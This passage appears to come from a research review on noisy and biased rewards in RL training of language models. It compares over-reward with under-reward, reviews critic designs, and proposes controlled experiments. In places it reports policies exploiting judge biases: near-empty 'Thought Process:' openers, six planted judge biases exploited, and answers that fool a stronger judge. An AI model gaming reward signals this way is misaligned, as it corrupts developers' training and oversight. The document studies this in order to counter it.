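Researchers could test what a robust method protects against by repeating the VIMPO experiment with three kinds of reward flip at the same initial rate: one drawn afresh each time, one fixed for each exact text, and one that depends on a common phrase. A method that succeeds only with fresh flips is robust to noise but not to bias. They should also measure $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, as Gupta and Joshi recommend. The test needs several model families, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

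### Over-reward and under-reward

DVPO restrains the critic's low predictions but preserves the high ones, which Zhu and colleagues consider necessary for exploration. Two other studies suggest that errors in the upper tail do more harm than errors in the lower tail.

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, studied self-rewarding training, in which the policy's own outputs determine its rewards. They first ran a controlled experiment to separate the amount of reward error from its direction. They generated 375,000 arithmetic problems and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on them with GRPO. Because they knew every correct answer, they could start from correct rewards and add errors in three stages. They used symmetric flips to set the total error, then asymmetric flips to set the balance between over-reward and under-reward, and finally tied the rewards to the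 policy's current predictions.

For a group of $G$ responses, a share $p$ of them correct, they measured the total error and its balance as

$$\rho_{\text{noise}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}|r_i - r_i^*|, \qquad \rho_{\text{symbias}} = \frac{\mathrm{FN}}{\mathrm{FP}} - \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where FN is the average under-reward and FP the average over-reward. Suppose 8 of 20 responses are correct and a quarter of each kind are flipped. Two right answers lose their reward and three wrong ones gain it, so the balance is $2/3 - 8/12 = 0$. Negative values mean a drift towards over-reward.

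More total reward error slowed learning and lowered final accuracy, and enough of it caused collapse. With the total held constant, final accuracy rose as the errors shifted from over-reward to under-reward. Tan and colleagues explain that under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, while over-reward gives wrong answers a positive advantage. Tying rewards to the policy's predictions strengthened correct updates when the policy's majority answer was right and harmful updates when it was wrong.

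Over-rewards and under-rewards can still differ in severity when the total error rate is the same. Suppose 90% of answers are right and 8% of all rewards are wrong. If every error is an over-reward, the checker accepts 80% of the wrong answers and $J$ is 0.2. If every error is an under-reward, it rejects only 9% of the right answers and $J$ is 0.91. When most answers are right, over-reward removes much more of the signal. This may explain part of the result, if the error rate stayed fixed as the policy improved.

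In a second experiment, Tan and colleagues rewarded agreement with the majority answer and used the known solutions to correct some of the errors during training:

| Errors corrected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Correcting 30% of the over-rewards helped slightly more than correcting all the under-rewards. But majority voting always produces at least as many over-rewards as under-rewards. When the majority answer is wrong, every response that gives it is over-rewarded, and the correct responses that go unrewarded can't outnumber those. Correcting every over-reward also leaves such a group with no rewards, so it gives GRPO no training signal, while correcting every under-reward leaves the wrong answers fully rewarded. The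 table shows which correction is most useful in self-rewarding training, but it doesn't compare equal numbers of errors.

Comparisons at equal $J$ are fairer, and they show a smaller difference. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Rate or Fate?*, with $J = 0.3$ on programming tasks, the policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With no errors, it scored 20.8. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports peak rewards for 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates. Swapping the two rates gives ten pairs with equal $J$. The combination with more false negatives did better in six, worse in three and equally well in one. Each setting used a single random seed, and the paper concludes that these differences don't establish a general preference.

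The case against over-reward only partly applies to a separate reward model. Giving a bad response a positive advantage reinforces it, whatever the source of the reward. But a frozen reward model doesn't raise its score for a response just because the policy has become more confident in it, so the self-confirming loop is largely absent. The loop could partly return if developers retrained the reward model on labels from the policy or a closely related model. Tan and colleagues' rewards lie between 0 and 1, so their experiments don't cover outlier rewards.

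Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, used a separate reward model with five output heads on a shared network, each trained on a fifth of the preference data. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with PPO on either the lowest or the highest of the five scores. The policy trained on the lowest score did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks, worse on 3 and the same on 1. Training on the highest score sometimes improved performance faster at first, for example on ARC science questions, but performance gradually declined over 1,000 steps.

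Yan and colleagues suggest that a prompt often has several good answers, so a policy that misses one can find another, whereas rewarding a bad answer pushes the policy in the wrong direction. However, an error that is the same for every response cancels out of the advantage. The harm must come from errors that vary between responses, and taking the highest score makes upward outliers more common. If each head independently gives a spurious 9.0 to one response in 100, the highest score is spurious for about 5 in 100, while the lowest almost never is. The comparison therefore supports removing upward outliers more than under-scoring in general. Several of the 16 benchmarks are parts of the same test, so they aren't independent evidence.

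Using the lowest score can also make training steadier because it covers a narrower range. Yan and colleagues tested this by replacing the five scores with random numbers for 200 steps. Performance fell most with a single random reward, less with the lowest of five, and least with a constant reward. For normally distributed numbers, the lowest of five has a standard deviation about a third smaller than a single draw. The highest of five has the same smaller spread, so the experiment supports narrowing the range of rewards but not choosing the lowest score in particular. On the main benchmarks, mixing the lowest score with the most confident head's score did about 2% better on average after 800 steps than using the most confident head's score alone.

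These results don't directly contradict DVPO, because Yan and colleagues change the reward while DVPO changes the critic. Lowering the reward for one response changes the average direction of the update, but lowering the baseline doesn't, at least when $\lambda = 1$. This may be why taking the minimum helped in the reward model but made little difference, or did harm, in the Robust Bellman critic.

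Which tail is more dangerous also depends on where the rewards come from. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes language-model judges that accept wrong solutions and rule-based checkers that reject right ones. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers. Protecting against low rewards makes sense with a rule-based checker like this one. With a learned reward model, training favors responses whose rewards are overestimated, so the upper tail is the greater concern even if the errors were balanced at the start.

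A fair test of the two tails would use groups with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. One run would add a fixed amount to the rewards of 10% of the wrong answers, and another would subtract the same amount from 10% of the right ones. Both changes would shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers equally, so any difference in accuracy would come from how the policy responds to the direction of the error. Researchers could repeat both runs with a limit on high rewards, a limit on low rewards, and a mirrored DVPO that narrows the upper tail and widens the lower one. If the mirrored version did as well as the original, exploration couldn't be the reason for DVPO's gains.

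### Rare extreme scores and common small biases

Training can collapse without the extreme rewards that, in Fu and colleagues' explanation, disrupt the critic and lead to collapse. The policy that learned to write near-empty openers could never receive a reward above 1, and Gupta and Joshi report that "Thought Process:" eventually made up 94.26% of its outputs. PPO also collapsed on one of the EasyPPO tasks, which didn't use a reward model.

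Common biases can take a long time to cause visible damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that planted eight biases in a language-model judge. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A bias can also lead to extreme scores later, as in the bullet-point example, so an outlier in a collapsing run may be a late effect of a common bias.

Researchers could separate the causes by training a small model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and adding known errors to those rewards. Each condition below starts with the same average error, 0.04 points per response.

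| Condition | Responses affected | Added reward | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, random | 1 in 200, chosen afresh | 8 | 0.32 |
| Rare, linked to a feature | The 1 in 200 with a certain phrase | 8 | 0.32 |
| Common, random | 40%, chosen afresh | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Common, linked to a feature | The 40% with a certain habit | 0.1 | 0.004 |

The random conditions are essential because they give every response the same chance of the extra reward, so the error adds no incentive to write one answer instead of another. If accuracy falls in the rare random condition but not in a clean run, the cause must be the variance of the updates. The linked conditions add an incentive. At $\beta = 0.05$, a bonus of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the common habit by $\exp(2)$, or about 7.4, which would raise its share from 40% to 83% if nothing else changed.

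The phrase and the habit should make answers worse by similar amounts, for example by replacing different steps of the working. Otherwise the policy could get the bonus without losing accuracy. The policy's average error will grow as it adopts a linked feature, so the researchers should raise the error rate in the matching random condition to keep the averages equal throughout training.

The researchers would then test each condition, along with a clean run, with four ways of computing the advantage: RLOO, which has no critic; PPO with an ordinary critic; PPO with EasyPPO's changes to the critic; and PPO with VRPO's filtering critic. They would run the versions with a critic at both $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. All runs should share the same learning rate, KL coefficient and treatment of advantages. They should also repeat the runs with PAR, since bounding the reward ought to help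 most in the rare conditions.

The main outcome would be accuracy against known solutions, compared both at equal KL divergence from the starting model and after equal numbers of steps. This would distinguish a critic that filters the error from one that only slows changes to the policy. A second experiment on open-ended prompts would need human raters who don't know which method produced each answer, because some answers can fool even a stronger "gold" judge. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, policies trained against reasoning models learned to write such answers.

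A single run would be almost useless for testing whether training is stable. Gupta and Joshi report that training against one judge collapsed with 5 of 10 random seeds on MATH. At that rate, the chance of seeing no collapse is one in eight with three runs and about one in a thousand with ten.

If only the rare random condition collapses, and only with an ordinary critic, the case for stabilising the critic is strong. If accuracy falls in both rare conditions but PAR prevents the drop, bounding the reward is the simpler remedy. A critic that filters would have to preserve accuracy in the linked conditions at $\lambda = 0.95$ and lose that advantage at $\lambda = 1$. If the common habit lowers accuracy under every critic, with or without PAR, developers would have to repair the reward model.
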